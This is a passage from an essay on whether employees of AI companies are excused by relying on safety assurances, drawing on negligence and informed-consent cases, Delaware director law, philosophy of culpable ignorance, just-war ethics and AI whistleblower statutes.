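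The *Bolam* test helps judge whether a professional was competent, but the engineer can't use it to work out which experts are right. In a field as divided as AI safety, she could probably find a respectable group willing to call the next model's risk low even if it was high. If such a group would exist 100% of the time when the risk was low and 90% of the time when it was high, finding one should raise her confidence that the risk is low only from 50% to about 53%. Much of the respectable opinion may also come from people who work for AI companies. Critics of *Bolam* similarly worried about letting the medical profession set the standard for judging its own members.

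The requirement of logic in *Bolitho* is more helpful, because a novice can sometimes spot when an argument leaves an objection unaddressed. This check is narrower than the one Johnson proposed for colliders, which also covers the experts' interests and working conditions.

An older case is even closer to the engineer's problem. In *Hucks v Cole*, a doctor knew that a patient's infected skin contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning, but he didn't give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the Court of Appeal still found him negligent. Lord Justice Sachs said that when a profession knowingly takes a risk of grave danger, a court must examine the practice anxiously "however small the risk", particularly if avoiding it would be easy and cheap. Similarly, an AI company that skipped a week of testing before a launch would have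 to explain why, even if it could find experts who thought the testing unnecessary.

### What patients are entitled to know

*Bolam* no longer governs what doctors must tell their patients about risk. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a pregnant woman with diabetes who had told her doctor she was anxious about a vaginal birth. There was a 9–10% chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. The doctor didn't mention this because she believed that women who knew would ask for a caesarean, and that this wasn't in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was gravely injured by lack of oxygen.

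The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk in a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The court refused to set a percentage threshold, because the importance of a risk also depends on what could happen, what the patient hopes to gain and what else she could do. The case was a Scottish appeal, but *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent* (Ruck Keene, 2023) notes that the law on informed consent is the same in England.

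The judges separated the question of how likely an injury is from the question of which risks a patient should be willing to run. These questions are easy to confuse in AI as well. Doctors are experts on the likelihood of injury, but their training gives them no authority to decide which risks a patient should accept. If *Bolam* applied to disclosure, how much patients were told would depend on how much their doctors respected them, even when the doctors agreed about the science.

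In this comparison, the patients are everyone a catastrophe would harm, and the engineer is more like a nurse who helps with the operation. If a nurse knows that the surgeon has concealed a 9% risk, her confidence in the surgeon's skill doesn't put that right. Likewise, even if the engineer fully trusts the safety team, she has to ask what the people exposed to the next model know about it.

*Montgomery* also suggests how a company should disclose risks. The court said a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely asking for a signature. A 186-page risk report could therefore leave the public poorly informed if ordinary readers can't find out from it what might happen to them. A doctor may withhold a risk if disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to stop her making a choice the doctor dislikes. By that standard,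 a company could justify redacting details that would help others build dangerous systems, but not hiding the size of the risk to keep people from demanding a pause.

The comparison is limited because people cannot individually opt out of a global catastrophe as a patient can refuse an operation, and a company could not get consent from everyone in the world. *Montgomery* gives people a right to information that matters to their own decisions, so in AI its reasoning supports honest public disclosure and a political decision more readily than a veto for each person.

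Eight years later, in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court limited the duty by holding that *Bolam* determines which alternatives are reasonable. A 39-year-old man had died of a heart condition after his cardiologist didn't offer him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. She hadn't thought it a reasonable treatment, because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis. The court's press summary gives the example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and rules out six, with the support of a responsible body of opinion. The doctor has to tell the patient only about the other four.

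*Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the decision, argues that the ruling is inconsistent with *Montgomery* and could undo much of the progress made by that case. The court feared that doctors would otherwise have to describe treatments they thought inappropriate and overwhelm patients with detail. That worry is sensible in a hospital ward, but the critics are right that whoever lists the options has a great deal of control over the choice. If an AI company's leaders decide that a six-month delay isn't a realistic alternative, their risk report may compare launching now only with launching next week. The engineer should ask which options they ruled out, and why.

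### The tests compared

The table puts *Bolam* and *Bolitho* together because *Bolitho* qualifies the earlier test.

| Test | The source | The person relying | The danger | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's assurance | An employer or supervisor who expressly says that the work is safe | A worker who trusted the assurance, even if he had been afraid | Must not be so obvious that a prudent person would stop | The worker's own doubts don't automatically defeat his claim; the cases set no rule for rival experts |
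| Section 141(e) | Acting within their apparent competence, and chosen with reasonable care if from outside | A director acting in good faith; a personal interest may remove the defence | No fixed limit, but directors must not overlook something obvious and important | Directors may not accept only the advice they like |
| *Bolam* and *Bolitho* | A responsible body of professional opinion | A professional with the ordinary skill of the field | A grave risk needs close examination, especially if it is cheap to avoid | Either side's practice is acceptable if its reasoning withstands logical analysis |
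| *Montgomery* | A doctor who takes reasonable care to explain the risks | A patient who decides for herself | Any risk that she would be likely to think significant | She must hear about the reasonable alternatives, as *Bolam* defines them |

The legal tests can give different answers in the same case, such as when the engineer finds the log of a failed test that her safety team's summary omits. Under the rule for workers, she could probably carry on, since a log she can't interpret is hardly an obvious danger. A director who ignored the same log could lose the protection of section 141(e) if it showed that the team's advice was wrong. Under *Bolam* and *Bolitho*, the team's rating would be acceptable if responsible experts would have made the same judgement for sound reasons. On *Montgomery*'s reasoning, the people exposed to the model should be told about the failed test if they would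 reasonably think it significant.

Delaware's grounds are the most useful to her because they mostly concern things she can control, such as whom she asks and what she does with a warning. But they were developed to protect directors from shareholders, so she also needs *Montgomery* as a reminder of the people outside the company.

### Why a legal defence does not settle blame

In Patrick Bolitho's case, the health authority admitted that his doctor had breached her duty by neither coming to see him nor making sure that a suitable deputy did. The authority still won, because his mother couldn't prove that the breach had caused his injury. Someone could accept that judgment and still blame the doctor for not coming.

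Courts also set a lower standard for liability than for good conduct. Veasey wrote that the Disney boards' procedures were "hardly paradigms of good corporate governance", but he held that ideals of good practice do not define standards of liability. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* describes this gap as a general feature of Delaware law, in which judges review directors by a more forgiving standard than the one directors are supposed to meet. The gap exists for policy reasons, such as encouraging useful risks, so a director who escapes liability may still have been careless.

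Liability can also fall on someone who has done nothing blameworthy. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence even if it chose, trained and supervised her well. The question is then who should bear the loss, and the best answer may be whoever can most easily afford it or insure against it.

Compensation claims also usually depend on someone being hurt. On a day when Charlton's car stayed on the rails at ten miles an hour, Beck would have had no injury to sue over, but Charlton would have been just as reckless. An AI company that takes a 1% risk of catastrophe will avoid it 99 times in 100, and after a catastrophe there may be no court left to hear the case. So a company lawyer who assures the engineer that nobody could successfully sue her for repairing the rack may well be right, but she still has to decide whether she ought to repair it.

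## When deference excuses a contributor

A shipowner is about to send emigrants across the ocean in an old, poorly built ship. People have warned him that it may not be seaworthy. He thinks about paying for an overhaul, but reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the builders. He watches it sail without worry, and he collects the insurance when it sinks.

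Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), held a shipowner guilty of his passengers' deaths, although the owner sincerely believed the ship was sound. The owner had "no right to believe" it on his evidence, because he had stifled his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had made the voyage safely.

The engineer has a better case than the shipowner. She can't inspect the model herself, and a safety team's report is much better evidence than trust in Providence. But she could still become confident the way he did. She might tell herself that earlier models caused no catastrophe and that her colleagues are decent people, and close a critic's article because it makes her anxious.

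Clifford thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, and he said that a man too busy to study a question should have no time to believe. This rule is too strict for the engineer, at least if "evidence" means evidence she has examined herself, because nobody at an AI company could check everything that her work depends on. Clifford did allow people to act on probabilities that don't justify belief, so she could follow his rule and still repair the rack. Whether she would be to blame for a disaster depends partly on why she didn't know about the danger.

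### Blame for not knowing

Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance* introduced the idea of a benighting act, an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant when she later does something wrong. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, reports that Smith identified three main kinds: investigating badly, preventing oneself from finding out later, and drawing poor conclusions from what one knows. For example, an engineer might skip a briefing on the risk report, mute the channel where colleagues post criticisms, or decide that a failed test means nothing because she wants the launch to go ahead.

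Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, gives the example of Anne, a lifeguard who pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have lived if she had used the procedure designed for infants. Anne didn't know about it because she had left her training early to smoke, although she knew she might miss something important. She was doing her best at the pool, so the obvious thing to blame her for is leaving the class. But most philosophers think her ignorance doesn't fully excuse what she did at the pool, though Smith and others have questioned this.

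Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have used the same idea to argue that people are to blame much less often than we suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their argument with John, who works at a fitness centre. He presses a button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

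1. John is to blame for the injury only if he is to blame for not knowing what the button did.
2. He can't choose his beliefs at will, so he is to blame for his ignorance only if it came from something else he is to blame for, such as throwing away the instruction booklet unread.
3. He is to blame for throwing it away only if he knew that this was wrong, or if he is to blame for not knowing.
4. The chain must therefore end with something that John did while knowing it was wrong.

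People seldom do wrong with full awareness, and it is hard for others to tell when they have. Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame for anything.

Zimmerman and Rosen might still be able to blame Clifford's shipowner, because Clifford says the man worked himself into his belief "knowingly and willingly". But a second owner might be so arrogant that he sends the same ship to sea without it ever occurring to him that a ship of his could be unsafe. Unless his arrogance resulted from a knowing wrong, Zimmerman and Rosen would have to excuse him, which is hard to accept.

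William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that blame for ignorance doesn't require a knowing wrong. He argued that people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, and didn't because of faults such as laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity. The second owner could easily have asked a shipwright. Neil Levy objects that a man who sees no reason to ask isn't unreasonable by his own standards, so expecting him to ask would be unfair.

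Levy's objection is strongest for someone whose upbringing or society gave her no hint that there was anything to find out. It is much weaker for someone whose job carries known duties of care. A lifeguard knows why she has to attend training, even when she isn't curious about it. An engineer whose company publishes reports on catastrophic risk has already had a strong hint. FitzPatrick's standard is the better one for judging employees, as long as "reasonably" takes account of what each of them could learn and how much she would have to sacrifice to learn it.

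### When she knows that she doesn't know

Guerrero argues that a person can be to blame for acting even when she isn't to blame for her ignorance. In his example, Douglas thinks hard about whether it is wrong to kill a pig for dinner and can't reach an answer. He has plenty of other food but kills the pig anyway because he likes the taste. If pigs do matter morally, Douglas's ignorance of that wasn't his fault, but he knew he might be doing something wrong.

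Guerrero draws from this case a principle he calls Don't Know, Don't Kill. If someone knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status, she is to blame for killing it unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to. This exception applies only if she took reasonable care in forming that belief.

How much care is reasonable for a contributor depends on what she is about to do. Guerrero compares two people who want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he can knock, put his head in and shout. Jill is going to demolish the house, so she should look in every room, perhaps twice. If both only shouted, they would have the same evidence, but only Jack would have done enough.

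The engineer may be in Douglas's position even after a careful inquiry. She has read the report, questioned the safety team and listened to its critics, and found the experts still divided. Nobody could blame her for not knowing who is right. But she can't say she thought the question was settled, so she needs another reason to keep contributing.

Guerrero extends his principle to activities other than killing. Under Don't Know, Don't Drive, someone who knows she doesn't know whether driving will lead to catastrophe for future people is to blame if she drives, unless she believes she has a compelling moral reason to. In a footnote, he adds that the principle could cover harms people cause jointly. A driver who is certain that her own car won't ruin the planet may still have a reason not to join a practice that would ruin it if everyone took part.

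Taken literally, this version would condemn nearly all work on powerful technology, since nobody can rule out every route to disaster. Guerrero considers relaxing his original principle so that it applies only when a person is less than about 80% confident. That might be sensible for killing trees, but accepting a 20% chance of human extinction would be outrageous, so no fixed level of confidence suits both cases. For AI, it would be better to lower the acceptable probability of disaster as the possible loss grows.

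The exception for compelling moral reasons also needs care. An engineer might reasonably believe that her company's models will help cure diseases, or that a less careful developer would otherwise take the lead. Either could be a compelling reason, but both are factual claims that she should examine as critically as the safety assurance. Her salary might also be a compelling reason if it pays for a sick child's treatment, but her enjoyment of the work isn't, just as Douglas's taste for pork wasn't.

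### A small share of a large risk

The engineer could also reply that she is a minor contributor, meaning that her part in a risk that many people jointly impose is small. Suppose 5,000 people build a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction. That is 8 million deaths on average, given about 8 billion people alive, or 1,600 for each person who worked on it.

Dividing the deaths equally overstates how many she could prevent by resigning, because the company would soon replace her. But even if her resignation lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a billion, it would still save eight lives on average.

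If she counts 1/5,000 of the expected deaths as hers, she should also count 1/5,000 of the lives the model is expected to save. Dividing both by 5,000 doesn't change which is larger, so sharing the work among many people doesn't justify a project whose risks outweigh its benefits.

An engineer who resigns bears all of the personal losses herself. She loses her whole salary, not 1/5,000 of it. The less difference she makes to the risk, the more those losses count by comparison, and this is the best argument for expecting less of minor contributors. However, nobody knows whether her departure would lower the risk by one in a billion, do nothing, or raise it because her replacement was less careful.

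### Soldiers who trust their government

Philosophers have thought hardest about minor contributors in the case of war, where a soldier may have to rely on his government's word that the cause is just. As Kutz describes the debate, traditionalists such as Michael Walzer hold that soldiers who fight by the rules do nothing wrong even if their war is unjust. Revisionists think that a soldier's permission to kill depends on the justice of the war.

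Estlund takes a position between them in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*. He begins with a jailer, Jason, who has to hold a man for 20 years for embezzling $1,000. Jason is sure anything over five years is indefensible, and he could easily let the man escape. Estlund thinks Jason should still carry out the sentence if it came from a fair trial. But if the public had jailed the man by voting to jail whomever they disliked, Jason could no longer say that someone else had properly looked into whether the man was guilty.

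Under what Estlund calls the honest mistake standard, a soldier should obey an order to fight, even in a war that is in fact unjust, if the order came from a process that made a competent and honest effort to find out whether the war was just. The soldier has to judge for himself whether the process was sound. Warning signs include official deception, severe limits on public debate, and too much power in the hands of those most eager for war.

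McMahan, in *Can Soldiers Be Expected to Know Whether Their War Is Just?*, is more doubtful. He gives three reasons why a soldier who is unsure should presume against fighting:

- Killing innocent people is generally worse than failing to save them.
- More armies have fought unjustly than justly. Suppose that in six wars out of ten one side was just, and that in the other four neither was. Only six of the 20 sides fought justly.
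- People tend to believe that their own side is right, so a soldier should distrust his sense that the war is just more than his sense that it is unjust.

The last reason applies well to AI companies, where an employee should be especially careful about agreeing with her own employer. The first applies less directly, because an engineer who repairs a rack is much further from any death than a soldier who fires a rifle. The statistical argument doesn't apply, because every AI developer's safety assurance could be true at once, whereas two armies can't both be right to fight each other.

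McMahan also thinks that a false belief excuses less when more is at stake. He imagines a soldier who has fairly good grounds for thinking that his war is just. If the war is small and he is unlikely to see fighting, his mistake may excuse him almost completely. If his side's victory would be a catastrophe and he would do a lot to bring it about, the same belief on the same evidence is a much weaker excuse. McMahan concludes that most soldiers in unjust wars have only a partial excuse, because few of them think seriously about whether they should fight.

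He adds that an excuse becomes less available the more often people use it. A soldier who knows that earlier soldiers pleaded ignorance also knows there is something to find out. Similarly, an engineer who has read her colleagues' public warnings can hardly say later that nobody raised the question.

In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, Lazar (2010) argues that McMahan asks too much. Leaders can conceal facts, sometimes for good reasons, such as protecting an intelligence source. Other facts, such as how many people the war will kill, can't be known when it starts. Lazar also asks how much we can expect of an ordinary 19-year-old soldier when experts on the ethics of war agree on so little. The engineer could likewise point to redacted risk reports and divided experts. But she usually has more time to decide than a soldier with orders to leave tomorrow, and she can resign without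 facing a court martial.

Estlund's defence of obedience is also hard to apply to her. His soldiers serve a state whose citizens can debate its decisions and vote its leaders out. A company's safety review may be honest and competent, but the people a catastrophe would kill have no vote in it and, unlike a defendant at a trial, nobody to argue their side. Renzo's *Fighting Unjust Wars* (2025) identifies a related problem for soldiers, whose victims aren't subject to the authority that gave the order.

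Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, defends obedience only under favourable conditions, one of which is that the authority has considered all the significant evidence available to the soldier. His defence therefore doesn't cover an employee with an important test result that her managers haven't seen. He also accepts that authority must give way when the wrong is severe enough, such as contributing to the imminent collapse of civilization. He doesn't think that killing innocent people in an unjust war is obviously severe enough, but a project that might destroy civilization is close to his example.

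If an elected government had examined the project in public, heard from its critics and approved it, the engineer would be much more justified in deferring. She would still need to ask whether the government had seen the worrying results.

### Being blameless and still bearing the cost

Even a full excuse might not entitle the engineer to keep everything she gained from the project. McMahan separates blame from liability. A person is liable to bear a burden if she has lost her right not to have it imposed on her, so that imposing it doesn't wrong her.

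Lazar explains the difference with a gunsmith who legally sells a weapon to a man without knowing that he plans to attack his former boss. She isn't to blame for failing to guess his plan, but she chose the risky business of selling weapons. On McMahan's theory, that choice gives her some responsibility for the threat and so makes her liable to some degree. The same reasoning applies to McMahan's careful driver, who isn't to blame for losing control of her car but chose to drive.

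Two conditions limit the harm anyone may inflict on a liable person. Necessity rules out causing more harm than it takes to avert the threat. Proportionality, in McMahan's narrow sense, requires that the harm fit the person's degree of responsibility. Lazar illustrates both with the theft of a vase. The owner is certain to stop the thief if she breaks a bottle over his head or tackles him, though the tackle would hurt him less and bruise her. Kicking his shins would hurt him least but might not work. If the thief is fully to blame, she may choose the bottle. If he is responsible but blameless, she may have to accept a bruise or a lower chance of success.

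Lazar thinks this theory leads to a dilemma. Many soldiers are cooks, mechanics or medics who contribute very little. An American Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft. If such small contributions are enough to make a soldier liable to attack, then taxpayers, voters and a gunner's former mathematics teacher are liable too, and so is almost everyone else. If they aren't enough, an army can't tell which enemy soldiers it may fight, and even a just war becomes impossible in practice.

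The dilemma is a good reason to reject any theory that makes small contributors liable to serious harm. Nothing in this debate justifies violence against people who work on AI. Hurting an engineer wouldn't stop the project and would be grossly out of proportion to her part in it. People who want the project stopped can also use lawful means, including courts, legislation and public argument.

Liability to modest, lawful burdens is easier to defend. Suppose a government delays a launch for six months of further testing, and the engineer loses her bonus. On McMahan's view, she could be liable to that loss even if she had done nothing blameworthy, because she chose to take part in a risky project and was paid for it, while the people the delay protects did neither. The delay would still have to do some good and last no longer than the testing required.

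### How much she should find out

An employee's duty to inquire depends on her role, what she can see, what she can understand and what asking would cost her. Some inquiries are so cheap that nearly anyone who does technical work on a frontier model could reasonably be expected to make them:

- **Read the public risk report**, or at least its summary, its list of limitations and any outside review. This might take an afternoon.
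- **Ask the safety team what would change its mind.** If it can name a test result that would make it withdraw its rating, she can find out later whether that result occurred. If nothing would change its mind, its rating tells her little about the model.
- **Hear the best critic**, preferably in the critic's own words and not in a colleague's summary.

She should decide in advance what she would do with the answers. Clifford observed that someone who strongly holds a belief, or even wants to hold it, can't investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. If she can't think of any answer that would lead her to raise an objection or change jobs, she is probably looking for reassurance. Writing down two or three such answers before she asks would make it harder for her to explain them away.

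She can stop asking once she has made these inquiries, received specific answers, and further reading seems unlikely to overturn what she found. By then she has done what most people in her position could be expected to do. But Clifford was right that an inquiry is never finished for good. A new model, a serious incident or a resignation from the safety team would be a good reason to ask again.

There are also limits to what anyone must foresee. Guerrero imagines a man whose kitchen light has two switches. He doesn't know that one of them also gives two people in New York heart attacks, by some completely obscure route. He isn't to blame for never having wondered about it. The engineer's case is different because her own employer has published reports about the possibility of an AI catastrophe.

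Asking might have made no difference. Suppose a contributor never questions the safety team, but the team would have given her a detailed, convincing and false answer if she had. On Guerrero's account, her ignorance is culpable only if her failure to ask caused it, and it didn't. We could still criticise her for being careless with other people's lives. But it would be unfair to blame the disaster on her failure to ask, since asking wouldn't have helped to prevent it.

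### Speaking up

An employee who reasonably fears losing her job for asking questions has a better excuse for keeping quiet. Whistleblower laws weaken that excuse by reducing the risk, but they don't protect everyone equally.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a covered employee who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but not proof. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports.

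However, the act covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but the infrastructure engineer may not, unless her duties include something like running the monitoring system. An older California law protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if nobody has broken a law.

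The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects many more workers than SB 53, including contractors and suppliers' staff, but unlike SB 53 it is limited to breaches of the rules. Workers are generally expected to report to their organisation or the authorities, and the directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public interest.

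Someone who can't report a specific danger can still join with others. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company can replace one worried engineer far more easily than a thousand, and each signatory runs less risk of retaliation than she would alone.

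The number of signatures is weaker evidence about the danger itself, since many signatories probably formed their views by talking to one another. Signing a letter also doesn't settle whether an employee should continue her own work. But Estlund's argument gives her a reason to speak out whether or not she continues. He thinks soldiers often know things the public needs to hear before it can make a decision that deserves their obedience, and the same is surely true of people who train AI models.

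### Three people given the same assurance

Suppose a company tells everyone in its building that the next model's catastrophic risk is low, and the model later causes a disaster. A safety researcher heard the assurance after seeing test results that pointed the other way. An infrastructure engineer heard it without having seen those results, as did a caterer who works for an outside firm and makes lunch for them both.

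| | Safety researcher | Infrastructure engineer | Office caterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge | Contrary results, and the skill to interpret them | The training system, but little about deception in models | Almost none |
| Her contribution | Her work supports the assurance itself | She keeps the training clusters running | She feeds the staff |
| What she should have done | Raised the results and insisted on an answer | Made the cheap inquiries and followed up anything odd | Very little, unless she came across a clear warning |
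| Does the assurance excuse her? | No, unless someone gave her a good explanation of the results | Largely, if she inquired; only partly, if she avoided finding out | Yes, though she hardly needs it |

The assurance doesn't excuse the researcher because she has a defeater for it. If she asks about the results and learns that a bug caused them, and a corrected test confirms this, she can rely on the assurance again. If her managers simply overrule her, she might compare herself to Jason, who carries out the sentence after the court has heard his objection. But Jason's decision sends one man to jail unjustly for 15 years, while an AI catastrophe could kill billions of people, so it is much harder for her to justify leaving the decision to her managers.

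Her silence would also mislead other people. Suppose her colleagues know that she normally objects to 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A colleague who starts with a 10% probability of danger and hears no objection should lower it to about 2.3%. If she has in fact kept quiet to protect her career, the engineer is relying partly on a check that never took place. The researcher is then partly responsible for the ignorance that excuses the engineer.

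Whether the engineer is excused depends most on her conduct. If she read the report, questioned the team and got specific answers, she has a strong excuse, although McMahan would call it partial because so much was at stake. If she muted every critic because she was waiting for her shares to vest, her position is much closer to the shipowner's. Her position would be worse still if she had found the log of a failed test and told nobody.

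The caterer's excuse hardly depends on the assurance, since few people would blame her for making lunch even if she had never heard any. She makes almost no difference to the model, could learn little by asking, and might suffer more than the engineer would from losing her job. But if she overheard two managers agreeing to hide a failed test from the safety team, her lack of training would no longer matter, because anyone can understand what hiding a test means.

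The law might treat the three contributors quite differently from how this section does, since its tests of reasonable reliance serve other purposes. SB 53 protects the researcher best, which fits the greater demands on her. If we are going to blame the engineer for saying nothing, it would be fairer to protect her too.

### Staying because of the doubts

An employee who has lost confidence in an assurance might stay because of that doubt. If the engineer runs the monitoring servers and knows that they lose data, she can press for repairs that a less worried successor might never request. When careful people leave, those who remain are more likely to approve the next model. McMahan's soldier likewise reflects that his replacement might be even more efficient at killing innocent people.

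Someone who stays on a project to reduce its risk is offering a justification rather than an excuse for trusting the wrong people. She claims that staying is right even if the safety assurance is false. Her defence could also satisfy Guerrero's exception, provided she has good grounds for thinking that she makes the project safer.

Anyone who wants to keep her job can argue that she should stay to be the careful one. If 1,000 employees each stay for that reason, the company keeps its whole workforce and may run no safer than before. The argument is also stronger for some jobs than others. A researcher who designs tests for deception can point to a danger her work might catch. An engineer whose only task is to make training faster would have to show that her influence in meetings outweighs the speed she adds.

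She can test the claim against her own record. Over the past year, did she get a faulty monitor repaired, delay something that needed delaying, or bring a problem to people who then acted on it? If not, she should ask why next year would be different. She could also write down what would make her leave, such as a launch while the monitors are still losing data, and give a copy to a friend outside the company who will hold her to it.
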